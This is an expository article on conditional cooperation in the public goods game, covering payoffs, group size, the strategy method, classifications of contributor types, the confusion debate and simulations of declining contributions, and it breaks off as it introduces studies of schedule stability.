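# Conditional cooperation in the public goods game: social norms, satisficing and group size

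## The public goods game and what is meant by group size

The public goods game is an experiment that economists use to study voluntary cooperation. Each member of a group receives the same sum of money, the endowment, and decides privately how much of it to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by a fixed factor and divides the result equally among all the members, including those who put nothing in. Each person earns the most by keeping the whole endowment, but the group earns the most when everyone puts everything in.

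The public goods game takes its name from the economists' term for things like clean air or street lighting, which benefit people whether or not they helped to pay for them. *Public Goods* (Ledyard, 1993), a survey of the early experiments, describes a simple version of the game. Four students each have $5 and put any amount from nothing to $5 into an envelope. The experimenter doubles the total and divides it equally among them. If all four give everything, each goes home with $10. But each dollar a student contributes returns only 50 cents to that student, whatever the other three do.

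### The payoffs

Call the number of players n, the endowment e, the multiplier r, and the contribution of player i cᵢ. Gächter and Marino Fages (2023), in *Using the Strategy Method and Elicited Beliefs to Explain Group Size*, give the player's payoff in its standard form:

payoff of player i = e − cᵢ + (r/n) × (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

The first part, e − cᵢ, is the money the player kept. The rest is an equal share of the multiplied pool. Contributing one more unit reduces the money kept by 1 and raises the share by r/n, so the player loses money whenever r is smaller than n. The group turns that unit into r units, so it gains whenever r is larger than 1. The game is therefore a dilemma only if r lies between 1 and n.

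With four players, one token each and a multiplier of 1.6, r/n is 0.4. If all four contribute, the pool of 4 grows to 6.4 and each player receives 1.6. If nobody contributes, each keeps 1. If three contribute and the fourth does not, the pool of 3 grows to 4.8 and everyone receives 1.2. The three contributors end with 1.2, while the fourth player, the free rider, also keeps the original token and ends with 2.2.

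| Other players who contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from keeping the token | Group total if the player contributes | Group total if the player keeps the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 6.4 | 5.8 |

Keeping the token pays 0.6 more in every row, so a player who cares only about money will keep it whatever the others do. Game theorists call such a choice a dominant strategy. All four players face the same table, so four payoff maximisers all keep their tokens and end with 1 each, when they could have had 1.6 each by contributing. No player can do better by changing only their own choice, so this outcome is a Nash equilibrium, and it is the only one in this game. The group loses out because each token kept gains its owner 0.6 but costs the other three players 0.4 each, or 1.2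 in total.

The table also shows why even a player who would gladly give a token for the common good has reason to wonder what the other three will do. If two of the four players contribute, each contributor gets 0.8, which is less than if nobody had contributed. At least three of the four must contribute for contributors to do better than they would if everyone refused.

### The marginal per capita return

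The fraction r/n is the marginal per capita return (MPCR), the amount each member, including the contributor, receives from one unit contributed. With an MPCR of 0.4, a member who contributes one unit gets 0.4 back, a net loss of 0.6.

*Are people conditionally cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001) used an MPCR of 0.4 with groups of four students in Zurich, who had 20 tokens each. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu, 2025) used the same MPCR in a far larger experiment in rural Honduras, with groups of five and a pool that doubled. In both experiments, a contributor gave up 60 per cent of each unit, but that unit became 1.6 units for the group in Zurich and 2 units in Honduras. Two games can thus have the same MPCR and still differ in how much the group can gain from cooperation, because one group has an extra member.

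Separating the effect of group size from the effects of the MPCR and the multiplier gets much harder as groups grow. If the multiplier stays at 1.2, the MPCR is 0.4 in a group of three and 0.04 in a group of thirty, so a contributor in the larger group gives up 96 per cent of every unit. Gächter and Marino Fages ran this pair of games. Keeping the MPCR constant instead requires a larger multiplier. *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms* describes games with groups of 10 and of 100, both with an MPCR of 0.3, so the multiplier was 3 in the small groups and 30 in the large ones. Members of the large groups could have made thirty times their endowment if they had all contributed fully.

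An experimenter who changes the number of players must also change the return each player gets from a contribution, the group's total return, or both. Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, examined the individual return and the number of members separately, and anyone who asks whether large groups cooperate less has to do the same. An experiment that adds people while keeping the private cost of giving the same is different from one in which that cost also rises, though both could be described as studying "larger groups".

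The prediction for payoff maximisers does not help in choosing between them, because it is the same for every group size n larger than 1 divided by the MPCR. With an MPCR of 0.3, that means four players or more, since three players would have a multiplier of 0.9 and the pool would shrink. The prediction is zero contributions in a group of ten and in a group of a thousand. If real contributions change with group size, the cause must be something other than the simple pursuit of money by players who understand the game.

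### One round or many, the same people or new ones

In a one-shot game, people decide only once. In a repeated game, they receive a new endowment each round and usually learn their group's total contribution before the next round starts.

Payoff maximisers contribute nothing in any round of a repeated game if they know when it will end and expect one another to act accordingly. In the last round, they give nothing because there are no later rounds to influence. Since nothing they do in the round before can change that, they give nothing then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Keser and van Winden (2000), in *Conditional Cooperation and Voluntary Contributions to Public Goods*, derive this prediction for a game of 25 rounds. Real people might still contribute early to encourage the others, and researchers use one-shot games mainly to rule this out. Fischbacher and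 colleagues had their subjects play only once for this reason.

A repeated game also needs a rule about who plays with whom. Membership can be fixed, so that the same people stay together in every round, or reshuffled, so that the experimenter draws new groups from a larger pool before each round. Researchers often call these arrangements "partners" and "strangers", though the strangers may well meet again. Keser and van Winden reshuffled twenty people into five groups of four before each of 25 rounds. Any two of them would share a group about four times on average, without knowing when. A stricter form of reshuffling ensures that no two people meet twice.

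In that experiment, partners contributed an average of 4.53 of their 10 tokens per round, and strangers 1.90. Partners already gave more in the first round, before anyone had seen what the others would do, so the prospect of staying together must have played a part. Earlier experiments had disagreed. Andreoni had found higher contributions among strangers, Croson had found them among partners, and Weimann had found no difference. Keser and van Winden suspected that these studies had too few independent observations. In a reshuffled session, every player can influence every other through a chain of shared groups, so twenty people count statistically as one observation. Their own comparison used six reshuffled sessions and ten fixed groups. Average contributions varied widely among the fixed groups, from 1.00 token to 9.45.

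### Fixed membership and fixed group size

Every group in that experiment had four members, among partners and strangers alike. The phrase "fixed group" is easy to misread because it can refer to who is in the group or to how many are in it. Strangers played with three new people each round, so their group's membership changed but its size did not. Their low contributions are therefore evidence about playing with changing people, but not about playing in groups of changing size.

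Fixed group size means that the number of players is the same in every round and that all of them know it. Fixed membership keeps the number the same but doesn't ensure that the players know it. For example, five people could play together through computer screens for an hour without learning how many of them there are.

Group size can be variable in three senses:

- The number differs between rounds or between groups. A player may be one of three people in one round and one of eight in the next.
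- The players do not know the number. Somebody who reads an appeal for donations online cannot count the other readers.
- The number changes because people join and leave, as in a club or a housing cooperative.

Real situations often combine these, but the consequences for a player differ. A player who knows the multiplier but not the group size cannot work out the MPCR. With a multiplier of 1.6, the MPCR is 0.8 in a pair and 0.16 in a group of ten, so the cost of giving a unit ranges from 0.2 to 0.84. Departures can remove the dilemma altogether. Five players with a multiplier of 3 have an MPCR of 0.6 and face the usual dilemma. If three of them leave and the multiplier stays the same, the remaining two have an MPCR of 1.5, and each makes money by contributing.

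### What people do

People initially contribute much more than nothing. Ledyard put the usual total at 40 to 60 per cent of what would be best for the group, with some players giving everything, some nothing and others an amount in between. When the same people play repeatedly, contributions fall.

The best figures for this pattern come from *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2021), which combined the results of 237 repeated games with 17,940 participants. It included only plain versions of the game, without communication or punishment, in groups of 2 to 100 people. Contributions started at an average of 49 per cent of the endowment and fell by 2.4 percentage points per round. At that rate, contributions in a ten-round game would end at about 27 per cent and average 38 per cent over all rounds. Zelmer found a similar average,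 37.7 per cent, in an earlier meta-analysis of 27 studies and 711 groups (cited in *Aging and wisdom*).

The fall in contributions eventually slows, and it tends to stop short of zero. *Empirically testing a relationship between cooperation and the prime numbers* draws on an experiment in which people played 27 one-shot games in a row. The average contribution dropped from 6.53 tokens in the first game to 1.64 in the ninth, and then only to 1.07 in the last. By the third game more than half of the participants were giving nothing, but 21 per cent still gave something at the end.

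Averages of this kind hide a lot of variation. In Keser and van Winden's 25-round experiment, only the strangers' contributions showed the steady decline that textbooks describe. The partners' contributions fluctuated at a fairly high level and then collapsed in the last few rounds, when there was little future cooperation left to protect.

In the Honduran experiment, 2,591 villagers played ten rounds in fixed groups of five, each with an endowment of 12 lempiras per round (the typical rural income was about 50 a day). Papamichalis and colleagues found that the average contribution fell from just over 7 lempiras to about 6, or from roughly 60 to 50 per cent of the endowment, which is less than half the usual rate of decline. The villagers did not know how many rounds there would be, so they could not prepare for the last one, which may account for some of the difference. Although the average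 fell slowly, contributions clustered around a low level and a high one after the third round. The number of people who gave 3 lempiras or less nearly doubled over the session, while the number who gave all 12 hardly changed.

A player who follows the dominant strategy would not behave in any of these ways, and neither would an altruist who gives the same amount whatever others give. Much of the research since 2000 has instead sought an explanation in conditional cooperators, who contribute more when others contribute more or when they expect others to. Chaudhuri (2010) surveys the work after Ledyard's in *Sustaining cooperation in laboratory public goods experiments* and classes many laboratory participants as conditional cooperators.

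The idea that people repay cooperation with cooperation predates the term "conditional cooperation", and Keser and van Winden traced it to Robert Axelrod's work on the prisoner's dilemma, a related two-person game. They added evidence from the public goods game. Their players often kept the same contribution from one round to the next, but when they changed it, they moved towards the other members' average from the previous round about 80 per cent of the time. This held for strangers as much as for partners, which counts against the idea that people were only being tactical. Fischbacher and colleagues then removed any future rounds that players could try to influence. They asked each of 44 students how much they would give in a single round for every possible average contribution of the other three members, and half said they would give more when the others gave more.

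## How conditional cooperators are identified and how common they are

Experimenters cannot identify conditional cooperators just by watching people play the game, because someone who gives 10 of 20 tokens may be matching what they expect from the others or may give 10 whatever the others do. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to know what the same person would give at many levels of contribution by the others, with everything else unchanged. Fischbacher and colleagues obtained this information with the strategy method, in which players state in advance what they would do in each situation that could arise. The economist Reinhard Selten had introduced the method in 1967 for a game about competing firms.

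### The strategy method step by step

The students in Zurich read the rules and correctly answered ten control questions about the payoffs. They then made two kinds of decision, with no time limit and without knowing what anyone else had chosen.

The unconditional contribution was the number of tokens, from 0 to 20, that the student wanted to put into the pool. This is the ordinary decision in a public goods game.

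Next, in the contribution table, the student entered how much to contribute for each possible average contribution of the other three members. This average was rounded to a whole token, so it could take 21 values, from 0 to 20. The 21 answers make up the student's schedule.

Any of the 21 entries in a student's table could cost real money, as could the unconditional contribution, so students could not make themselves look generous for free. After everyone had finished, one participant threw a four-sided die to pick the member of each group whose table would count. For the other three members, the unconditional contributions counted, and the experimenters used their average to look up the fourth member's contribution in the table.

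Suppose the four members make unconditional contributions of 4, 6, 8 and 10 tokens, and the die picks the fourth member. The other three gave 6 on average. If the fourth member's table has a 5 next to an average of 6, that member contributes 5 tokens instead of 10. The group then contributes 4 + 6 + 8 + 5 = 23 tokens, and with an MPCR of 0.4 each member receives 9.2 from the pool. The fourth member also keeps 15 tokens and ends with 24.2.

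The member with the table in effect moves last, after the other contributions are settled. A player who cares only about money will therefore enter 21 zeros, whatever they think of the other players' intelligence or motives.

The unconditional contribution is harder to interpret, since a selfish player might use it to get the member whose table counts to contribute more. With an MPCR of 0.4, this is profitable only if that member adds more than 1.5 tokens for each extra token the selfish player contributes. Someone who exactly matches the average of the other three adds only a third of a token, so the selfish player would have to expect a much larger response.

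### From schedules to types

These four invented schedules, with 5 of the 21 entries each, illustrate the patterns that researchers look for.

| Average contribution of the others | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect matcher | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Imperfect matcher | 0 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Free rider | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hump-shaped contributor | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

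Both matchers are conditional cooperators. Fischbacher and colleagues also included students whose schedules sometimes dipped, provided that their contributions had a positive Spearman rank correlation with those of the others, significant at the 1 per cent level. This statistic measures how consistently one quantity rises with another, whatever the size of the steps. A free rider had to enter zero in all 21 places. There was no exact rule for hump-shaped contributors.

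Of the 44 students, 22 were conditional cooperators, 13 were free riders and 6 were hump-shaped contributors. One of the remaining three gave a single token whatever the others gave, and the other two followed no recognisable pattern. Only four of the conditional cooperators were perfect matchers. Most of the others gave less than the average they were responding to, and only 11.9 per cent of all entries by conditional cooperators were above it. Fischbacher and colleagues called this conditional cooperation with a "self-serving bias".

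The types also differed in their unconditional contributions, which were not used to classify them. Conditional cooperators gave 8.4 tokens on average, hump-shaped contributors 9.0 and free riders 2.0. If all the free riders had cared only about maximising their own payoffs, they would have given nothing, unless some of them hoped to influence the member whose table would count.

Other researchers repeated the experiment but drew the lines between the types in different places. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, collected 17 replications with more than 7,000 participants and sorted them all by one set of rules. The rules, as Allen, Karachiwalla and Rakshit (2025), in *Are Poor People Conditionally Cooperative?*, set them out, are these:

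- A free rider contributes zero in every entry.
- An unconditional cooperator contributes the same amount, above zero, in every entry.
- A conditional cooperator has a schedule that never falls and ends higher than it starts, or one whose Pearson correlation with the others' contributions is at least 0.5.
- A triangle cooperator, Thöni and Volk's name for the hump-shaped contributor, has a schedule that rises to a peak and then falls. Small irregularities are allowed if the correlation is at least 0.5 before the turning point and at most −0.5 after it.

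The Pearson correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Some schedules meet the rules for both conditional and triangle cooperators, and a tie-breaker then compares the last entry with the average of all the entries. Suppose a player enters 0, 5, 10, 15 and 12 in the five columns above. The correlation is about 0.9 and the schedule also has a peak, so it meets both rules. The last entry, 12, is higher than the average of 8.4, so the player counts as a conditional cooperator. If the last entry were 7, it would be below the new average of 7.4, and the player would count as a triangle cooperator.

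Under these rules, about 61 per cent of participants in the 17 replications were conditional cooperators, 19 per cent free riders, 10 per cent triangle cooperators and 4 per cent unconditional cooperators. Conditional cooperators were more common than in Zurich, and free riders were much less common.

Neither set of rules depends on how much a person gives, so someone whose entries rise only from 0 to 2 tokens can count as a conditional cooperator, just as a perfect matcher does. Schäffer, Král and Kun (2025), in *New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the Public Goods Game*, object to calling such a person a cooperator. They put the contribution table to 265 people in Hungary, mostly university students, in an unpaid online survey. By the 2001 rules, 80.4 per cent were conditional cooperators. When Schäffer and colleagues sorted the same answers by amount, 42.6 per cent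 of the sample were perfect matchers and another 16.6 per cent always gave at least as much as the others. But 13.6 per cent, whom they call "conditional free riders", never gave more than the others and usually gave less.

Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy make the same distinction in less judgemental terms, between strong and weak conditional cooperators. They proposed these categories after a statistical procedure had grouped contribution schedules by similarity. Strong conditional cooperators match the others' contributions, while weak ones give more when the others do, but raise their contributions by clearly less. In a later experiment, they found that about a quarter of participants were strong conditional cooperators (*The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, 2022). The headline figure of 50 or 60 per cent for conditional cooperators thus includes both people who would sustain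 cooperation among themselves and people who would let it gradually decline.

### How far the shares vary

The share of conditional cooperators has been even higher in some recent samples. Gächter and Marino Fages found 80.9 per cent among 936 young adults in Britain, with only 4.9 per cent free riders, in an online experiment with real payments. Their use of Thöni and Volk's rules cannot fully explain the higher share, because the Hungarian survey found almost the same share with the stricter rules from 2001. The move from the laboratory to the internet cannot fully explain it either, because Kocher and colleagues had already reported 80.6 per cent for a group of American students in a laboratory in 2008. Nobody has fully explained why Zurich and these later samples differ so much.

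The order of the types is more stable than the percentages. Gächter and Marino Fages found similar shares of each type in groups of different sizes. They also cite Weber and colleagues (2023) for the finding that the distribution of types is similar across cultures, and Gächter and colleagues (2022), among others, for evidence that the types are stable over time. In Zurich, the students filled in a second, hypothetical table after the experiment, and it was almost identical to the first. This shows that their answers were not random, but it tests stability over only an hour or so.

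Eichenseer and Moser (2019), in *Conditional cooperation*, checked whether the same people would be conditional cooperators in a simpler game. They had 232 Americans fill in the contribution table online and play a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which one player chooses whether to send or keep, and then the other does. Both get 20 points if both send and 10 if both keep. If only one sends, the sender gets nothing and the other gets 30. Participants said what they would do as second mover after each choice, and the researchers counted those who would send only if the first player had sent as conditional cooperators.

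Of the 134 conditional cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma, 93.3 per cent were also conditional cooperators in the public goods game. A large overlap would be expected by chance, because 79.3 per cent of all participants were conditional cooperators in the public goods game. The selfish players are more informative about consistency. Of the 78 people who always kept their points in the prisoner's dilemma, only 27 were free riders in the public goods game, while 44 were conditional cooperators. About 80 per cent of strong conditional cooperators were also conditional cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with 50 per cent of weak ones. Eichenseer and Moser suspect that the public goods game makes some selfish people look cooperative because it is harder to understand.

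Most of this evidence comes from students and internet users in rich countries. In 2024, Allen and colleagues used a version of the contribution table with 1,248 households in rural Mozambique. Interviewers gave each respondent 100 meticais (about $1.55) and asked how much they would donate to a new school meals programme if none of seven other households in the community donated, if one did, if two did, and so on. A coin toss determined whether these answers or an unconditional answer would count.

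Under Thöni and Volk's rules, only 16 per cent of the respondents were conditional cooperators and fewer than 1 per cent were free riders, while 57 per cent fitted none of the types. The largest group, 30 per cent of the sample, gave less when more of the other households gave. When the interviewers asked about volunteering for shifts at the school instead of giving money, 35 per cent offered less as others offered more.

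The school meals programme differs from the standard game in ways that could produce this result. Respondents heard how many households would donate but not how much. The programme needed money for small purchases such as soap, so a respondent might reasonably have thought that a donation mattered less once seven others had made one, whereas in the laboratory game the twentieth token is worth as much to the group as the first. Allen and colleagues think that both the payoffs and people's preferences may have differed from those in earlier studies. Conditional cooperators were somewhat more common among households who saw their community as close-knit. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that telling people their neighbours have donated will always raise more money for a local cause, but it cannot show that people in rural Mozambique would fill in the standard table differently from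 students in Zurich.

### Whether the schedules predict contributions

Researchers also test a schedule by using it to predict what a person will do in an ordinary game, where people decide without seeing the others' contributions. The prediction also requires the person's belief about what the others will contribute. If someone expects the others to give 10 tokens on average and has entered 6 next to 10 in the table, the predicted contribution is 6. Gächter and colleagues named this the attitudes and beliefs (ABC) approach, in which the schedule is the attitude.

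Gächter and Marino Fages had participants fill in a table and then play an ordinary one-shot game, in which they also earned money for correctly guessing the others' average contribution. The most common difference between the contribution predicted from the table and the actual contribution was zero. But among people with the same predicted contribution, those who expected the others to give one token more on average gave about 0.4 tokens more themselves. Actual contributions therefore seem to depend more on expectations than the answers in the table suggest.

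These results suggest that the schedules reflect how people actually play, but they don't show why people fill them in as they do. A player who wrongly believes that matching the others' contributions earns the most could give the same rising schedule and then contribute accordingly.

### Rising schedules against computers

Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, tested this possibility by having 72 participants play with computers as the other group members. Contributing still cost the player money, but no other person received a share. Neither a selfish player nor one who cared about the other members' earnings had a reason to contribute, so both should have entered zeros throughout.

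About half of the participants gave rising schedules anyway, the same share as in Zurich. They had answered the usual control questions beforehand. Burton-Chellew and colleagues also asked them whether a player's most profitable contribution in a single round depends on what the others contribute. It does not, because keeping a token always earns more. Conditional cooperators were more likely than free riders to misunderstand the game. On this account, the familiar types partly reflect how well players have understood the rules. In 2010, Ferraro and Vossler had found a similar spread of types in a game with computers.

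In *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games?*, Katuščák and Miklánek (2020) summarise several ways in which the standard procedure could mislead people. The instructions use the word "investing" for a project, which may suggest a risky venture that pays off only if others invest too. Only one of the four commonly used control questions shows the conflict between private and group interest. The table has 21 rows, each with a different average, which may suggest to people that their answers should vary.

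The experiment with computers shows that concern for the other members' earnings is not necessary for a rising schedule, but the cause need not be confusion. People who are used to matching one another may match a computer out of habit. Some participants may also have wondered whether somebody, perhaps the experimenter, would collect the computers' earnings.

### The replies, and the replies to them

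If people cooperate because they do not know the best strategy, telling them what it is should reduce their contributions. In *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023) told some participants which strategy would maximise their own income and which would maximise the group's, and left others to work it out. The information had no statistically significant effect on the schedules, on contributions in a repeated game or on beliefs about the others. Granulo and colleagues concluded that confusion about the best strategies is unlikely to explain the usual pattern. This is probably the most direct response to the claim that cooperation reflects confusion, because the experimenters tried to remove the confusion while keeping real people in the group. The result does depend on participants having understood what they read.

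Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, repeated the 2016 study with a stricter quiz. Participants received feedback and could not continue until they had answered all ten questions correctly. Wang and colleagues then asked them how much a player should contribute to maximise their own benefit if the others had contributed 30 units in total. Only 2.5 per cent of participants in one experiment and 4 per cent in another got this wrong. Wang and colleagues attributed contributions in games with humans to social preferences (concern for how others fare), and suggested that people may contribute in games with computers because they follow social norms.

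Two groups of critics responded within months. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, pointed out that Wang and colleagues had also asked the question from the 2016 study in one of their experiments, and that 74 per cent of participants got it wrong even after passing the quiz. Participants' schedules also still rose in the game with computers. Someone who understands the game should be able to answer both the quiz and the 2016 question correctly. Strømland and colleagues suggest that some people know that contributing nothing is best when the others' contributions are fixed, but still think their own choice could influence the others within the same round.

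In *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) objected that Wang and colleagues had credited the longer quiz with reducing confusion without comparing it to a shorter one in a separate group. In *Reply to Strømland et al*, Wang and colleagues maintained that experimenters should minimise confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation.

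How many people seem confused depends heavily on the question. In the same experiment, the figure was 4 per cent with one question and 74 per cent with the other. A third study, by Fosgaard and colleagues, asked 2,042 participants a question like the one about the 30 units, and about 40 per cent answered incorrectly. Strømland and colleagues cite this study as evidence that confusion substantially affects the distribution of types, while Gächter and Marino Fages cite it as evidence that the distribution is "mostly robust" to misunderstanding. Both descriptions may be fair, because confusion can change the shares of the types without changing which type is the most common.

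Before this exchange, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, had also found signs of confusion in most of the 616 people they studied in Switzerland, either when they played with computers or when asked about the game. Burton-Chellew and West have drawn on the idea that players are confused to argue that people in repeated games are learning what pays.

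In the Hungarian survey, however, people who understood the payoffs better were more likely to match others' contributions. Schäffer and colleagues asked their respondents to calculate two payoffs, and 138 of the 265 got both right. Of these, 55 per cent were perfect matchers, compared with 29 per cent of those who made a mistake. Six per cent of those who calculated correctly gave less than a quarter of their endowment whatever the others did, compared with 16 per cent of the rest. If conditional cooperation were only a failure to understand the payoffs, those who calculated correctly should have matched less often. But the money in this survey was imaginary, and someone can calculate a payoff correctly without noticing that giving nothing is always the most profitable choice.

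### How much of the response is concern for others

Nobody in this dispute denies that a large share of participants fill in rising schedules. They disagree about the motive, and "conditional cooperation" may have several. Katuščák and Miklánek tried to measure them separately. Their participants played in groups of four real people, with 10 tokens each and an MPCR of 0.75, and could try out different contributions on a screen that displayed everyone's earnings. Each participant then filled in four contribution tables:

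- In the standard table, they responded to the average that the other three members had chosen to contribute.
- In another, the other members' contributions were copies of what three people outside the group had chosen. The members had not chosen these amounts themselves, so there was no kindness on their part to repay.
- In another, a computer drew the other members' contributions at random. There was now no human behaviour to imitate, but a participant who disliked earning more or less than the others still had a reason to match them.
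- In the last, participants responded to the average of three random numbers that had nothing to do with what the others contributed or earned.

The contributions in the schedules rose with the numbers even when the numbers were meaningless. By comparing the slopes, Katuščák and Miklánek attributed about two thirds of the average response in the standard table to whatever caused this rise, a quarter to a dislike of unequal payoffs, a tenth to conformity, and almost none to repaying kindness.

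Two thirds is a share of the average slope, not the share of conditional cooperators who are confused. The leftover causes include anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences a decision, and Katuščák and Miklánek could not separate this from confusion. Participants who completed several similar tables may also have carried the same pattern from one to the next. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that the standard table records only how people want to treat one another. It also avoids the main objection to the games with computers, because real people benefited from every contribution.

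The best evidence that some of the response comes from concern for others is from experiments that vary what others stand to gain or lose. Fallucchi and colleagues compared the schedules of strong conditional cooperators under different financial incentives. These players matched others' contributions only when doing so increased the group's total earnings, whereas players who were merely copying the number they were shown would have matched it regardless. Baader, Gächter and colleagues varied the payoffs of two-person dilemmas and found that second movers were more likely to cooperate in return when they had less to gain from defecting, and when defecting would have cost the first mover more.

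Random error could also produce that second pattern, because people make more mistakes when a mistake costs them little. Baader and colleagues therefore had participants play 64 different dilemmas, and estimated each person's amount of error and the weight they placed on the other player's earnings. Most gave those earnings a positive weight. They conclude that conditional cooperation depends on how a person's concern for others interacts with the incentives of the particular game, rather than being a fixed trait. If they are right, the 50 per cent in Zurich and the 81 per cent in Britain apply only to the particular games played, and the same people could be classified differently in another game.

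## Why contributions fall when most people cooperate conditionally

A conditional cooperator who is as willing to cooperate as before can still give less from one round to the next because they expect others to give less. To explain the decline, researchers therefore try to separate how much players are willing to give at each level of others' contributions from how much they expect others to give.

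The ABC approach combines the two. Gächter and Marino Fages write it as

aᵢ(bᵢ) → cᵢ

Here aᵢ is player i's schedule, bᵢ is the average contribution player i expects from the others, and cᵢ is player i's own contribution. Fischbacher and Gächter (2010) used this approach in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* to study why cooperation declines, before the approach had a name.

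### Two worked examples

Suppose four players each contribute 80 per cent of the group's average contribution in the previous round. If each gives 10 tokens in the first round, each gives 8 in the second, 6.4 in the third and about 1.3 in the tenth.

Suppose that three players exactly match the average of the other members, while the fourth always gives nothing. The matchers start at 12 tokens. Each sees two contributions of 12 and one of zero, an average of 8, and so gives 8 in the second round. They then see an average of 5.3 and give that in the third round.

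| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of four players who give 80 per cent | 10 | 8 | 6.4 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Each of three exact matchers beside a free rider | 12 | 8 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 2.4 |

The first example shows that cooperation can decline even without a free rider. All four players are conditional cooperators whose schedules never change, but each wants to give a little less than the average, so the average falls.

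In the second example, the matchers are not trying to get away with less than anyone else. Four of them would keep up any level of contribution they started from. Even if they started at different amounts, they would converge on the average and the total would stay the same. But a player in a public goods game cannot withhold contributions from one member only, so the matchers respond to the free rider by giving less to one another as well. The free rider also loses by this. With an endowment of 20 tokens and an MPCR of 0.4, the free rider earns 34.4 tokens in the first round and 26.4 in the third. (In a larger group, one free rider makes up a smaller part of the average, so the decline would be slower.)

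Both examples assume that players expect the others to repeat what they gave in the last round. Real players may revise their expectations more slowly, or become pessimistic without prompting.

### Schedules and beliefs over ten rounds

Fischbacher and Gächter measured schedules and beliefs for the same 140 students in Zurich. The students filled in the contribution table from the 2001 experiment and played ten rounds in reshuffled groups of four, with 20 tokens per round and an MPCR of 0.4. In every round, they also guessed the average contribution of the other three members and earned a small bonus for accuracy. Three of the six sessions began with the table and three with the ten rounds, so that comparing the two orders would show whether experience affected the schedules.

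The students' schedules showed that 55 per cent were conditional cooperators, 23 per cent free riders and 12 per cent hump-shaped contributors. Average contributions started at about 8 tokens and fell by about 0.64 tokens per round. Beliefs about what others would contribute fell too, in all six sessions, but were slightly higher than actual contributions almost throughout.

Fischbacher and Gächter found that the students formed their beliefs by a simple rule:

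new belief = 0.118 + 0.415 × the others' last average contribution + 0.569 × previous belief

A student who expected 10 tokens and saw the others give 6 would expect about 8.3 in the next round. Students updated their beliefs in much the same way in the first five rounds and the last five. People lower their expectations only part of the way towards what others gave, which slows the decline in contributions. *Genetic Susceptibility for Individual Cooperation Preferences* reports similar results from another ten-round experiment. Contributions were again slightly below beliefs, and participants' initial beliefs had no significant influence after the second round.

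### How well the predictions matched

If the ABC approach worked perfectly, a student's contribution would rise by one token for every token in the predicted contribution, and the belief would have no further effect. The estimates were 0.24 tokens for the prediction and 0.67 for the belief, partly because 10 per cent of students had schedules that fitted none of the types. Without them, the estimates were 0.44 and 0.55. These add up to almost one, so the typical contribution was about halfway between the amount in the schedule and an exact match of the belief. Someone who expected 10 tokens and had entered 5 in the schedule would give about 7.3.

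The students therefore gave more in the ten rounds than their schedules implied, and Gächter and Marino Fages later found the same pattern in one-shot games. Fischbacher and Gächter suggest that some students gave extra to keep the others' expectations up. This was reasonable even though the groups were reshuffled, because a student had a 72 per cent chance of meeting any given player again. The extra giving also shrank over time. Based on separate estimates for each half of the game, the student who expected 10 and had entered 5 would give 7.5 tokens in the first five rounds and 6.7 in the last five.

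Predictions and beliefs together accounted for only about a third of the variation in individual contributions, but nearly all of the downward trend. When Fischbacher and Gächter controlled for both, contributions fell by 0.06 tokens per round, which was not statistically different from zero.

### Which part causes the decline

Falling beliefs and partial matching reinforce each other, so the trend alone does not show which one starts the decline. Fischbacher and Gächter separated the two effects with simulations that started from the students' actual first-round contributions and beliefs and kept the experiment's groups. They varied how the simulated players responded to others and formed beliefs.

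| How players respond | What they expect | What happens to contributions |
|---|---|---|
| They match their beliefs exactly | What the others gave last time | They stay at about 8 tokens |
| They match their beliefs exactly | What the estimated rule gives | They stay nearly stable |
| They respond as real students did | What the others gave last time | They fall much faster than in the experiment |
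| They respond as real students did | What the estimated rule gives | They fall about as fast as in the experiment |

The way the students formed beliefs about others' contributions could by itself have reduced contributions by at most 14 per cent over the nine rounds after the first. In the simulations, contributions collapsed only when players only partly matched what they believed others would contribute. In the experiment, the students' beliefs fell mainly because they saw contributions fall.

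Fischbacher and Gächter estimated the belief rule and the weights from the same ten rounds they then simulated, so the close fit in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks. The contrast between exact and imperfect matching does not depend on that fit.

They also tested how much the mixture of types mattered, by giving every simulated player the same average schedule:

contribution = 0.956 + 0.425 × the others' average contribution

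Contributions fell almost as they had with the real mixture of schedules. If players expect the others to repeat their last contributions, contributions under this schedule fall from 8 tokens to 4.4 and then 2.8, and level off at about 1.7. With the real mixture, they kept falling in the last rounds, as they did in the experiment.

This simulation does not quite show what would happen without free riders, because the average schedule still includes their zeros. Without the 23 per cent of students who entered only zeros, the average schedule is roughly 1.2 + 0.55 × the others' average. Contributions in a group of such players would still fall from 8 tokens to 5.6 in the next round, and would level off at about 2.8. The Zurich students thus resemble the first worked example more than the second. Free riders made the decline faster and deeper, but most of it would have happened without them.

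### Schedules that change during the game

All of this assumes that a student's schedule stayed the same for ten rounds. Fischbacher and Gächter asked for it only once, so they could not check whether any individual's schedule changed. In *The stability of conditional cooperation*, Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020) had 134 students at the University of Trento state their schedules again in every round.

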